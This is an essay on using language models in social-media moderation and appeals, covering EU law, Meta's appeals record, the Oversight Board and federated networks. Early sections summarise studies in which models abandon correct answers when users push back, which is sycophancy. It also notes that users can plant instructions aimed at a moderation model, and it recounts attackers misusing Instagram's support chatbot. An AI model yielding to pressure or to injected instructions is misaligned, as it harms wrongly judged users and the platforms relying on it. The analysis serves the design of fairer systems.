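Appeals only serve a purpose if the reviewer is willing to change decisions, but abusers could get any removed content restored from a reviewer who always gave in. A test of how a model responds to pushback therefore has to count both how often it abandons a correct answer and how often it corrects a wrong one.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, did both on multiple-choice questions with eight models that are now old. After a model answered, they challenged it with a different answer from another model. When the first answer was wrong, the challenging answer was right.

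| How the challenge arrived | Gave up a correct answer (%) | Corrected a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, for the model to judge | 31 | 56 |
| As a user's reply, with full reasoning | 45 | 66 |
| As a user's reply, in a formal tone, with no reasoning | 16 | 32 |
| As a user's reply, asserting only what the answer "should be" | 76 | 93 |

Confident assertions changed the most answers, but they changed correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The models were best at telling good challenges from bad ones when they saw both answers side by side. More detailed reasoning also persuaded them more often, even when it led to the wrong conclusion. In an appeals system, that would favour users who have the time or skill to write a long argument, or a chatbot to write it for them.

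Newer models resist pressure better. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models with their reasoning switched off, pressing each three times to accept a particular answer. The models ended up accepting the wrong answer in 1.3 percent of conversations about easily checked facts, but in 29.7 percent of those about logic puzzles where disproving the user's answer took many steps. Most of the failures on these puzzles came from models that could not solve the puzzle anyway. Models that could solve it reliably gave in only 3.5 percent of the time.

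Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than repeating the claim. When Yang and colleagues let two of the models reason at maximum length, neither gave in on any puzzle or set of equations.

These results suggest that a model's resistance depends largely on whether it can check the claim. If a user insists that her post contains no slur, the model can check the post. If she says that she belongs to the group the slur targets, or that she was quoting a stranger, the post may not show whether this is true, in which case more reasoning will not help. The closest comparison in the experiment is a set of questions about quantities that nobody could know. On average, models endorsed the user's invented figure in 8 percent of those conversations, but the rate ranged from zero for two models to 35.6 percent for another. Believing every unverifiable claim would reward liars, but a platform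 cannot reject them all without failing honest users whose posts depend on context.

Asking a model to reconsider without giving it new information may do more harm than good. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that these empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. None of these experiments involved moderation, and Yang and colleagues tested models without standing instructions like a platform's policy. An objection to a removal also differs from an empty challenge because it shows the model which decision the user wants.

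### The attack on Instagram's support tool

A widely reported attack on Meta in 2026 involved an AI customer-service chatbot rather than a moderation model. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) draws on internal Meta documents to report that hackers used the chatbot to reset other people's passwords. They attacked roughly 34,000 accounts, breached about 20,000 of them, and changed the user names of more than 3,500. The Obama White House's old account, dormant since 2017, began posting insults about Donald Trump.

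The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, although Isaac and Tan report that the hackers found the flaw in May. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the AI tool itself worked as intended. Meta blamed separate code that failed to check whether the email address given for a password reset belonged to the account.

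On the day it discovered the attack, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links the tool had sent. It also put the affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. Meta promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review account recovery across its platforms. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, the company decided to pause one experiment (a chat for forgotten passwords) and keep its other AI products running.

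### How much should a platform reveal?

Publishing a prompt lets users and auditors compare the model's instructions with the public rules, but it also lets abusers study those instructions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* notes that some moderators may keep their prompts private because they fear "easier circumvention". Publishing some parts of the system is riskier than publishing others.

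| What the platform could publish | Value to users and auditors | Value to abusers |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and exemptions | High, because they show what people may post | Low, although some people will post as close to the line as they can |
| A list of current code words | Low for most users | High, because it shows which codes the platform has missed |
| The score at which a post comes down | Moderate, because it shows whether a decision was close | High, because it shows how far they can go |
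| The exact prompt and model version | High, because researchers can rerun decisions | High, because they can rehearse in private |

Transparency and resistance to manipulation conflict most over whether to publish the exact prompt and model version. Someone who tests disguised posts on a live platform risks losing an account with each attempt. With the platform's prompt and a downloadable copy of its model, that person can try thousands of versions without the platform seeing them. Researchers need the same freedom to test the system at that scale.

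One compromise is to publish the rules but keep the thresholds confidential, as OpenAI's moderation service does. Chance and Chang describe this as a layer of opacity. Secrecy also gives only partial protection, because abusers can learn a lot by posting and seeing what gets removed. When a model returns a verdict instead of a score, there may be no threshold to hide.

Auditors with confidential access could examine more of the system. They could run the real prompt on test posts and publish the error rates without publishing the prompt. Users would have to trust auditors whose work they could not fully check, and the auditors would need to be independent of the company and have enough access to find problems. Researchers in Europe have already found that a promise of access is not enough.

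Platforms could also publish old prompts after replacing them. While a prompt is in use, they could post its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The fingerprint would not reveal the text, but an auditor who later received the prompt could confirm that it was the version in force on a given day.

The definitions and exemptions should be public, since a rule such as clause 4.3 gives abusers little help. There is a stronger case for keeping code words and thresholds secret, provided that an auditor can inspect them.

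### People can be fooled too

Governments, criminals or employers can pressure or bribe human moderators, and liars can deceive them. Moderators also get tired, and a convincing story may sway them more than it should. But they don't all fail in the same way at once. Suppose a trick fools one moderator in ten. If 1,000 posts use it and each goes to a different person, about 100 will get through. If one model judges them all, the trick may work on nearly every post or on almost none.

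That uniformity protects everyone when the trick fails, but when it works, abusers can repeat it until somebody notices, possibly on every platform that uses the same model. A group of human moderators is more likely to include someone who spots the trick and warns the others. The model's operator can apply a correction everywhere at once, but a company that has cut its human staff may take longer to discover the problem.

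The person who writes a model's prompt can be bribed or threatened, even though the model itself cannot. That person can change every decision by editing it, whereas a corrupt moderator can change only the cases that reach them. A log of prompt changes, like the one Palla and colleagues propose, would make such an edit easier to trace, as long as the same person cannot also edit the log.

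## What happens when a user appeals?

Even a model that nobody can trick will remove some posts that break no rule. If the network takes down the bus post, its author has to persuade someone to review it. In the European Union, she has three places to try.

| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence | With what force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform | The platform, with qualified staff supervising | The post, the rule and whatever the form lets her add | The platform carries out its own decision |
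| Out-of-court body | Independent reviewers | The post, if the platform sends it, and her side of the story | Advisory |
| Court | A judge | Whatever both sides produce | Binding |

At every stage of an appeal, the user needs to know which post broke which rule. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion in March 2026. The notice cited Meta's fraud and deception policies, but according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never told her which post was the problem, so she had nothing specific to dispute. The German regulator that enforces the DSA received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025. The most common complaint was that platforms had restricted accounts, content or services without properly saying why.

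### The platform reviews its own decision

Platforms settle nearly all appeals internally. The European Commission counts 165 million decisions appealed this way since the DSA began to apply. Platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million, after complaints that were free and didn't require a lawyer. The other 115 million or so decisions stood, and the total doesn't show how many of them were right.

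An appeal is most useful when it gives the reviewer new information. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) reports the preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the appeal forms did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence. The woman who wrote the bus post could have disputed its removal on such a form, but she could not have explained that the slur came from a man on the bus. The reviewer could have helped her only by interpreting the same post and rule differently.

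Meta denied breaking the law. It said it had changed its appeals tools since the DSA came into force and was confident they complied. A final decision against the company could have brought a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's case against Meta ended after the company offered to change its forms. The Commission made the offer legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry it out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) lists two changes to appeals: a text box in which users can explain their complaint, and room for up to three attached files. Users may not see either until the end of March 2027.

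The finding on appeals therefore remained preliminary. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports the Commission's statement that closing the case does not mean it found Meta compliant with all the relevant rules. The Commission can open new proceedings, but none on Meta's moderation or complaint routes are open now. The wider investigation continues into deceptive advertising and disinformation, the visibility of political content and tools for monitoring elections (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

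Meta's commitments cover what a user can put into an appeal but don't specify who will read it. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, told Ströbele Romero that Meta should explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. Dimitratou also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

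A classifier that scores posts for hate speech can't use the explanation a user writes in an appeal's text box. A language model, like a person, can read it alongside the post and the policy's exemption for posts that condemn hate speech. But users can also write false claims in the box, or instructions aimed at the model.

### An outside body

If the platform refuses to restore the post, the user can go to an out-of-court body. One, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. That link might worry a user in a dispute with Meta, though the centre has often ruled against Facebook and Instagram.

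According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, a user starts a dispute by filling in a free online form. Staff check that the dispute falls within the centre's scope, then ask the platform for the post, which it has 30 days to send. The centre's reviewers then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions, with reference to human rights. They would compare the bus post with the public rule, so they could rule for its author even if the fault lay in a prompt they never saw.

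A decision takes 65 days on average. When a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, the centre found that the blurred image complied with Meta's rules, and Meta restored it in March. That delay may be tolerable for a portfolio photograph, but people will have stopped discussing a news event long before a post about it is restored.

The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year, and about half were eligible.

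| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 12,400 | Nearly 3,000 | 59% |

In another 7,378 cases the platform sent no content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. These wins are procedural, because nobody independent has examined the post or account and the platform does not have to restore it. Adding the defaults to the reviewed cases gives a total of 10,285 decisions, of which platforms "lost" 88 percent. That figure makes their moderation look far worse than the evidence supports. Tech Policy Press (2025) reported an earlier figure with the same flaw, that the centre had overturned more than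 three-quarters of 1,500 decisions. The overturned decisions included both mistakes and cases in which the platform had supplied nothing.

Defaults are most common in disputes over accounts. To review a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. It says platforms sometimes claim they cannot find the post, or send the text of the user's profile instead, which is of little use. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. If a company really cannot find the post that led it to close an account, its own staff could not have reviewed the appeal properly either.

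Winning after a full review may not change anything. TikTok restored a Romanian user's content and removed the account penalty after the centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. But the centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three civil society organisations, mostly over hate speech that platforms had left up. It ruled for the organisations in about two-thirds of these disputes, and knew of only a handful of decisions that platforms had carried out. Platforms do not consistently report what they do with the centre's decisions, so outsiders cannot work out how often a win leads to a remedy.

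Few users take their appeal to an out-of-court body. The European Commission says that these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed. At the average rate since the DSA began to apply, users of all platforms would have filed about 41 million internal appeals in six months, or roughly 23,000 for each of those disputes. The gap may be narrowing, since Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. It complains that platforms still do too little to tell users that such bodies exist.

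### Court

Users can still go to court, whatever the outside body decides. A judge can order the platform to restore a post and penalise it for refusing, as the Brazilian electoral court did when it threatened Meta with a daily fine during the presidential campaign. Depending on the country, a judge may also be able to make the platform produce its records. In a dispute over a language model's decision, those could include the prompt, the model version and the output.

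But a lawsuit would cost the user who wrote the bus post far more than the post is worth to her. Suing makes more sense for someone like Hanson, whose income depended on her accounts. American users have a weaker case because the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to carry.

### Why overturn rates are not error rates

An overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses. It depends on who appeals as well as on how often the platform is wrong. Two platforms that each remove a million posts and make mistakes 5 percent of the time can have different overturn rates if different kinds of users appeal.

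| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 5,000 (one in 10) | 2,500 (one in 20) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 9,500 (one in 100) | 19,000 (one in 50) |
| Overturn rate if reviewers are always right | 34% | 12% |

Platform A has nearly three times the overturn rate of Platform B, although both make the same number of mistakes. Platform A's notices may be clearer, so that people who broke a rule understand why and do not appeal, while Platform B's may persuade people who did nothing wrong to give up. In that case, a regulator who treated a high overturn rate as a sign of poor moderation would penalise the better platform.

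Reviewers can also be wrong. The Commission's 30 percent is the share of appeals in which platforms reversed their own decisions, so it depends partly on how willing they are to admit mistakes. Some reversals reflect new information rather than an error in the first decision.

Selection is even stronger at the outside body, Appeals Centre Europe, where about three-quarters of the cases reviewed concerned posts that platforms had refused to remove. The headline figure of 59 percent therefore mostly reflects missed violations and is a poor guide for a user whose own post was removed. More than 1,000 of those cases came from the three civil society organisations, which look for hate speech and choose what to submit. For posts removed as hate speech, the category closest to the bus post, the centre overturned the platform's decision in 35 of 77 cases, or 45 percent. For posts left up after a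 report of hate speech, it overturned the decision in 1,006 of 1,433 cases, or 70 percent.

With suspended accounts, the platform also affects which cases are reviewed, because it decides when to send the centre the content. Out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, the centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned about 50, or 35 percent. The true share of wrongful suspensions could be anywhere from about 1 percent, if every suspension it could not review was correct, to about 98 percent, if all of them were wrong. The 35 percent figure narrows that range only if the reviewed cases resemble the rest, and there is no particular reason to think they do.

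These figures combine decisions by word filters, classifiers, human reviewers and LLMs, so they do not show how often language models' decisions are reversed. They also do not show who or what decided the internal appeal, so a reversal could be a person correcting a model or the reverse. Most of the decisions predate the largest known shift to LLMs, since the centre's figures stop in March 2026, when Meta announced its plans. To measure how often a language model's decisions fail on appeal, a platform would have to record the system used at both stages and publish the results separately.

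### The account bans of 2026

Losing an account is much worse than losing a post, and most complaints about appeals in 2026 concerned accounts. In July the New York Times described several people whom Meta had banned. Hanson appealed, and Meta refused a week later. Constantin quotes the refusal: "You cannot request another review of this decision." Hackers seized Athenia Rodney's accounts, which Meta then deleted over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Meta restored another user's account, banned it days later over copyright and then restored it again.

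More than 60,000 people have signed a petition that asks Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The signatures show how many people care about the problem, but they don't measure the number of wrongful bans, because some signatories may never have lost an account and some may have broken the rules.

Meta blamed older tools for all five bans that the newspaper raised, but did not say what had handled the appeals. Notebookcheck contrasts Meta's March promise to keep people in the lead on such appeals with the experience of users who were rejected within days, were not told which post was at issue and could not request another review. A refusal after a week does not prove a machine wrote it, since an overworked employee could write the same letter. Constantin adds that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had reviewed accounts and appeals.

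A Toronto woman reported a similar experience in September, according to CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She said Meta had permanently shut down her Facebook and Instagram accounts without warning, and that she could turn only to AI chatbots. A chatbot can help explain a decision, but talking to it is an appeal only if it can restore the account or pass the case to someone who can.

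European users in Rodney's position would not necessarily do better, because Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Someone whom a platform wrongly accuses of the most serious offence on its list may therefore have fewer places to appeal than someone whose joke it removed.

### What the Oversight Board said about banned accounts

The Oversight Board heard such complaints for years but could not act on them, because its rules do not let users appeal to it over a disabled account. In June 2026 it decided its first account case, which Meta had referred. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted an image of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had permanently disabled the account in 2025.

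The Board upheld the ban because the threats were credible and the user had kept breaking the rules after many warnings. But it was careful not to endorse Meta's general approach to accounts, and it criticised the process for failing both the journalist and the user. Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The delay also gave the user fewer chances to learn what he had done wrong and change his behaviour.

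Meta's rules were also hard to follow. Strikes are penalty points that build up on an account. One Meta page listed a possible 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, and another listed it after ten. On Instagram, the only penalty Meta applied to an account before a permanent ban was to block it from broadcasting live, a feature available only to users with more than 1,000 followers. Many users therefore went from a warning that had no effect on them to a permanent ban.

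More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta was disabling their accounts or believed the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Some could not appeal at all, and others received a refusal within moments of appealing. These reports are anecdotal, as the Board acknowledges, and people with a grievance are the most likely to write in. Even so, a refusal within moments is unlikely to have followed a careful human review.

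Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles instead of formal recommendations. Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal and see the reasons for a ban even after they lose access to the account. Platforms should tell them what part automation played. The Board suggests that platforms try letting people mark which exception they think applies, such as satire or news reporting. It also says that an appeal is not effective if platforms "run the same decision through the same automated process" and expect a different answer. It welcomes the use of AI for more thorough reviews, but wants platforms to prioritize human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

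In Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026), Board member Michael McConnell says the appeal mechanisms banned users face are often "opaque, impractical or unavailable". Meta said it would respond in two months.

The journalist in this case wanted Meta to remove an account, while Rodney wanted one restored. Both got a proper review only through contacts or publicity. An appeals system that works this way does not treat like cases alike, even if its eventual decisions are accurate.

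### May a language model hear the appeal?

The EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform use a language model to help with an appeal, but not to decide one alone. As worded, the rule applies whether the user wins or loses. American law has no comparable rule, so a platform in the United States can let a model decide appeals by itself.

The Board raised the strongest objection to doing so. A model that classifies 95 percent of all posts correctly may do much worse on appeals, because the wrongful removals it reviews are posts it has already misclassified. Suppose users appeal 1,000 wrong decisions. One reviewer is wrong 20 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the original ones. The other is the same model that made the decisions, and it repeats 70 percent of its mistakes.

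> independent reviewer: 1,000 × (1 − 0.20) = 800 wrong decisions caught
>
> same model: 1,000 × (1 − 0.70) = 300 wrong decisions caught

After appeal, 200 people still have a wrong decision if the independent reviewer handles the cases, compared with 700 if the same model does, and each of those 700 has now been told twice that they broke a rule. If the model has no randomness and receives exactly the same input, it will repeat every mistake.

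The 300 successful appeals in this example may not reflect better judgement either. If the model has a 70 percent chance of choosing REMOVE for a post, a second run will restore it three times in ten by chance. To make a better decision the second time, the model needs new input, such as the author's explanation, the rest of the thread or a prompt that directs it to the exemptions.

A platform could use a different vendor's model for appeals. That should help, but two models that learned from similar text may make some of the same mistakes, such as treating a reclaimed slur as abuse. The platform can measure this overlap by giving the second model a set of decisions already known to be wrong and counting how many it corrects. It also has to count how many correct decisions the second model reverses, because a model that granted every appeal would correct every mistake but also restore every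 threat whose author appealed.

Human reviewers can lose their independence too. In the German experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, a single wrong suggestion from an AI system misled people far more often than balanced arguments did. An employee who opens an appeal and sees "REMOVE, clause 4.2" at the top of the screen is in much the same position. A model that assists with appeals should probably give the arguments for and against restoring the post, and the employee should read the post before seeing any recommendation.

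Speed is the clearest argument for giving models a larger role in appeals. A model can reread a post in seconds, whereas Hanson waited a week for an internal decision and disputes at Appeals Centre Europe take about two months. Instagram's 90-minute suspension of the No Kings account during the group's day of action was long enough to do harm. A fast, imperfect review may help such a user more than a careful one that comes too late, as long as the careful review is still available afterwards.

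Unlike a form, a model can also hold a conversation. It could ask the user who wrote the bus post whether she was repeating someone else's words, explain which clause decided the case and invite her to respond. Huang recommends this use of language models, and the Oversight Board thinks Meta's AI assistants may help explain rules to users at key moments, provided that their answers match the policies. However, the model might give in to users who keep arguing, especially when it cannot check a claim, such as who said what on a bus.

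People can fill in Appeals Centre Europe's forms in seven languages, while the EU has 24 official ones. Users in Lithuania submit more eligible disputes per capita than those in any other EU country except Belgium, but they cannot fill in the form in Lithuanian. A language model could accept appeals in Lithuanian today, although someone would have to test how well it judges Lithuanian posts. It could also recheck removals that nobody appealed, which would help people who do not know they can complain or have given up on complaining.

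Many users still want a person to review their appeals. The petition's signers ask for human review, and many commenters to the Oversight Board object that no human was involved even in appeals over longstanding accounts. But in the 2022 experiment on Facebook users, the outcome mattered more than who decided, so it is hard to say how much of the anger at Meta is about the use of machines. Most of the people who complained had also received no clear reason and had no chance to explain themselves, and they might have resented a human reviewer who treated them the same way.

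Unlike a model with a fixed prompt, a person can decide that the rule itself produced the wrong result, as the Oversight Board did with the "cowardly bot" comment.

A platform could combine the two by letting the model restore posts quickly but leaving every refusal to a person. With the invented figures above, the model would immediately restore 300 of the 1,000 wrongly removed posts. A human reviewer whose errors were independent of the model's would then restore 80 percent of the other 700, or 560, for a total of 860. That is more than either would restore alone, and people would review fewer cases. In Europe, staff would still have to supervise the model's restorations. The people who reported the posts would also need a way to object, because some of the posts the model restored would be abusive.

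## Can federated networks use them fairly?

On a federated network, separately run servers exchange posts through a shared protocol. Moderators on different servers may judge the same post under different rules, and none can overrule the others. A user who loses an appeal may therefore find it harder to tell who made the decision than on Facebook, where one company is responsible. Volunteers run many of these servers and could benefit more than Meta from a language model's help, but they have far less money and staff to check its output.

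### How Mastodon and Bluesky divide the work

Gürtler (2025), writing for the research institute CEPS, compares federated platforms to email. A Gmail user can write to a Yahoo user because both services follow the same standards. Mastodon, free software for running a social network similar to X, works similarly. Anyone can install it on a server, and the server's users can follow people on other servers through a protocol called ActivityPub. The servers that use this protocol, with Mastodon or other software, make up the fediverse. Lemmy, fediverse software for discussion forums, had about 36,000 monthly active users in early 2026, according to Connected Places' *FR#152*.

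When someone posts on Mastodon, her server sends copies to the servers where her followers have accounts. Each server's administrators set their own rules and decide what to do with their copy. They can also defederate from another server, which means they stop exchanging posts with it. *Decentralised content moderation* points out that no central institution can delete a server or impose a policy on every server.

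In *Moderating the Fediverse*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2022) uses Mastodon to compare the federated model with that of closed platforms. Rozenshtein considers the dominance of a few giant social media companies an aberration in the history of the internet, whereas most proposals for better moderation assume it will always continue.

Bluesky's AT Protocol divides the work differently, by task instead of by community.

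| Part | What it does | Power over a post |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data server | Stores a user's posts | Can delete the post or close the account |
| App | Gathers posts and displays them | Can hide the post from people who use the app |
| Labeller | Attaches labels such as "rude" | Can get the post hidden or marked for people who use its labels |

Anyone may run any of these three, but the company behind Bluesky runs all of them and hosts more accounts than anyone else, so the network is less decentralised in practice than its design allows. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) apply only to its own app, and other apps on the protocol set their own terms.

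### One post on three servers

Suppose the woman who wrote the bus post has an account on Riverside, a Mastodon server for her town that uses the invented Rule 4. She has followers on Haven, a support community for people who have suffered racist abuse, and on Openfield, which has very few rules. A Haven member sees the slur and reports the post.

| Server | Rule on slurs | What its moderators can do | Who can hear an appeal |
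|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside (her own) | Users may quote a slur to condemn it | Delete the original or suspend her account | Riverside's administrators |
| Haven | Nobody may spell out a slur | Remove Haven's copy, or block her or all of Riverside | Haven's administrators, if they choose to listen |
| Openfield | None | Remove Openfield's copy, though no rule requires it | Openfield's administrators |

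The member who reports the post can forward the report to Riverside, whose moderators should find that the post follows their rule. Haven's moderators can still remove their copy, because it breaks Haven's rule. The post then stays visible on Riverside and Openfield but not on Haven.

Neither server has made a mistake, but the author may never find out what Haven did, because a Mastodon server sends warnings only to its own members and accepts appeals only from them. To object, she would have to work out why her followers on Haven had stopped replying and then write to administrators who have no obligation to her.

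On Bluesky, a moderator might handle the report in Ozone, the AT Protocol's moderation tool. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* lists options including labelling the post, taking it down or closing the report without action. But if the author keeps her account on an independent data server, Bluesky cannot delete anything there. A forum post, *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation*, explains that the company's labeller instead marks her post as taken down. Bluesky's app can then hide it, but another app may still show it. Bluesky also has labellers for particular countries. Each hides posts that break local law, but only for people who subscribe to it.

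She could ask Bluesky to remove its label, and ask any other labeller to remove its own, but neither Bluesky nor another labeller could overrule the other. Until recently, she might not have known there was anything to appeal. Rodericks (2026) admits in *Introducing the moderation inbox* that Bluesky had no way to contact people whose accounts were on independent servers. Since 30 October 2026, a test version of an inbox has shown them notices about their accounts and let them appeal, but only if they use Bluesky's app.

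### Too few moderators

*Labour pains* (2025), a study of Mastodon's growth, traces the fediverse to the free software movement, whose contributors often work out of personal interest or for a perceived public good instead of for pay. That motivation has to sustain moderation as well as programming. The best recent figures on moderators come from the *Social Web Trust Safety Needs Assessment Report 2025* (2026) by IFTAS, a non-profit that supports them. It found one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 in the previous survey. IFTAS warns that the change may reflect moderators leaving, growth in accounts, or a different mix of server sizes among respondents.

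One in five administrators and moderators reported trauma or exhaustion, according to IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026). In the previous year's survey, only 18 percent of communities had moderators available around the clock, according to IFTAS's *What's Missing, What's Next* (2025). In the other 82 percent, a threat posted at night could stay up until a moderator woke. Both surveys were voluntary, and exhausted moderators may have been more or less likely than others to respond.

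Spam has overtaken child sexual abuse material as most teams' main concern. In the earlier survey, moderators lacked tools for both problems, as well as for intimate images shared without consent, phishing and malicious internet addresses. Software can match known abuse images against a database of digital fingerprints and catch much spam from the behaviour of accounts, so a language model that reads policies is not the obvious tool for most of these problems. It would help more with quarrels, insults and borderline posts like the one about the bus.

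### When administrators block a whole server

If Riverside's moderators ignored real abuse, Haven's moderators could not make them act. Haven could block the abusers one at a time, but new ones might keep arriving. Defederating would protect Haven's members from everyone on Riverside at once, including people who have not attacked them yet.

Blocking a server also cuts off people who have done nothing wrong. If Haven blocks Riverside because five of Riverside's 2,000 members harass people on Haven, the other 1,995 can no longer reach anyone there, and Haven's members lose contact with their friends on Riverside. No court would consider that a proportionate penalty for an individual, since it depends on where she has an account and not on what she did. She can move to another server, but she first has to learn that the block exists.

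Blocks by large servers have the greatest effect. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, note that a user whose server loses contact with the most popular servers loses access to much of the fediverse. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (2026), which followed Mastodon for a year, treats each block as a change to the network itself, because it closes a channel that posts could have travelled through.

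Few volunteer moderators have time to investigate thousands of servers, so many rely on blocklists that others have compiled. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues examined five widely used blocklists and four related tools, and interviewed 12 Mastodon moderators in seven countries. The lists differed in their goals, their criteria and how much they explained. On some, entries were chosen because many other servers had blocked them, and on others because of severity or the maintainers' judgement. The moderators worried about false positives and wanted to filter lists by category, see comments and evidence for each entry, and vote on entries.

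A blocklist built on agreement can make a decision look better supported than it is. Suppose a list includes any server that five of ten trusted communities block. If one community investigated the server and four others copied its decision, all five votes rest on one investigation. A mistake then spreads to every server that imports the list. To correct it, the blocked server's administrators would have to persuade the list's maintainers, and then every administrator who had saved an old copy.

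IFTAS expects shared trust signals to replace separate blocklists. In its announcement of the 2025 survey, it also predicts that some administrators will stop federating with everyone by default and accept only servers they have approved. That would protect their members from servers set up for abuse, but those members could not see posts from a new server until it had earned approval.

### What Bluesky's figures show

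Bluesky publishes more about its moderation than most small networks could. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) counted 41.4 million users, 9.97 million reports from users, 16.49 million labels and 2.45 million takedowns. Automated systems applied 95 percent of the labels, mostly to adult images. People applied all the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Bluesky says its automated detection combines behavioural rules, pattern matching, databases of known abuse material and models trained for moderation. The figures are therefore mainly evidence about human moderators and older automation rather than LLMs.

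People reviewed every appeal, which meets one of the main demands of the Santa Clara Principles. Appeals came from 267,509 users, less than one percent of the total. Bluesky takes this as evidence that most of its decisions stand without challenge. But Rodericks explains that the labels on adult content usually came with no message because there were so many, and people can't challenge a label they don't know about. Bluesky's section on appeals also gives no overturn rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the reviewers changed a decision.

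In October 2025, Bluesky began an experiment that reduced the visibility of replies its systems judged toxic, off-topic, spammy or in bad faith. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79 percent. Readers evidently saw less that upset them, but the fall does not measure how many harmless replies the systems also made less visible.

*Open or Blocked Skies?* (2026) mapped blocks among 34 million Bluesky users, including those made through shared lists, and found that they outnumbered official takedowns by several orders of magnitude. A person who blocks someone owes them no hearing, because nobody has a right to another user's attention. That argument is harder to make for a list with thousands of subscribers, because its maintainer can cut someone off from a large audience without giving a reason.

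### What European law requires of a small server

The Digital Services Act covers small servers. *Taming the "Free"*, a University of Amsterdam guide for administrators by Van Rijnswou and Verboom, classifies fediverse servers as online platforms, the category with the appeal duties described earlier. But most of those duties do not apply to micro and small enterprises. *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises*, a page from Bulgaria's communications regulator (CRC), defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and either annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros.

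In the legal text from the Council of the European Union, the exemptions for such a server work out as follows:

| Article | Duty | Does it apply to a small server? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Offer users a contact that does not rely solely on automated tools | Yes |
| 14 | Explain the rules and enforce them diligently | Yes |
| 15 | Publish a yearly report on moderation | No |
| 16 | Let people report illegal content | Yes |
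| 17 | Give reasons for restricting a post or account | Yes, if the server has the user's contact details |
| 20 | Run a complaints system with qualified staff | No |
| 21 | Take part in out-of-court disputes | No |

Article 19 exempts servers like Riverside from Articles 20 and 21 but not from Article 17. If Riverside removed the bus post, it would have to give the author a statement of reasons but not an internal appeal. The ban on deciding complaints entirely by machine is part of Article 20, so a two-person server could let a language model reject every complaint, while Meta could not. The author could still sue, but few people would take a volunteer to court over one post.

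Her position on Haven is even weaker. Article 17 protects "affected recipients of the service", and it is unclear whether that includes someone whose post reached Haven from another server. Haven's operators might also say that they have no contact details for her, although their software could send her a message.

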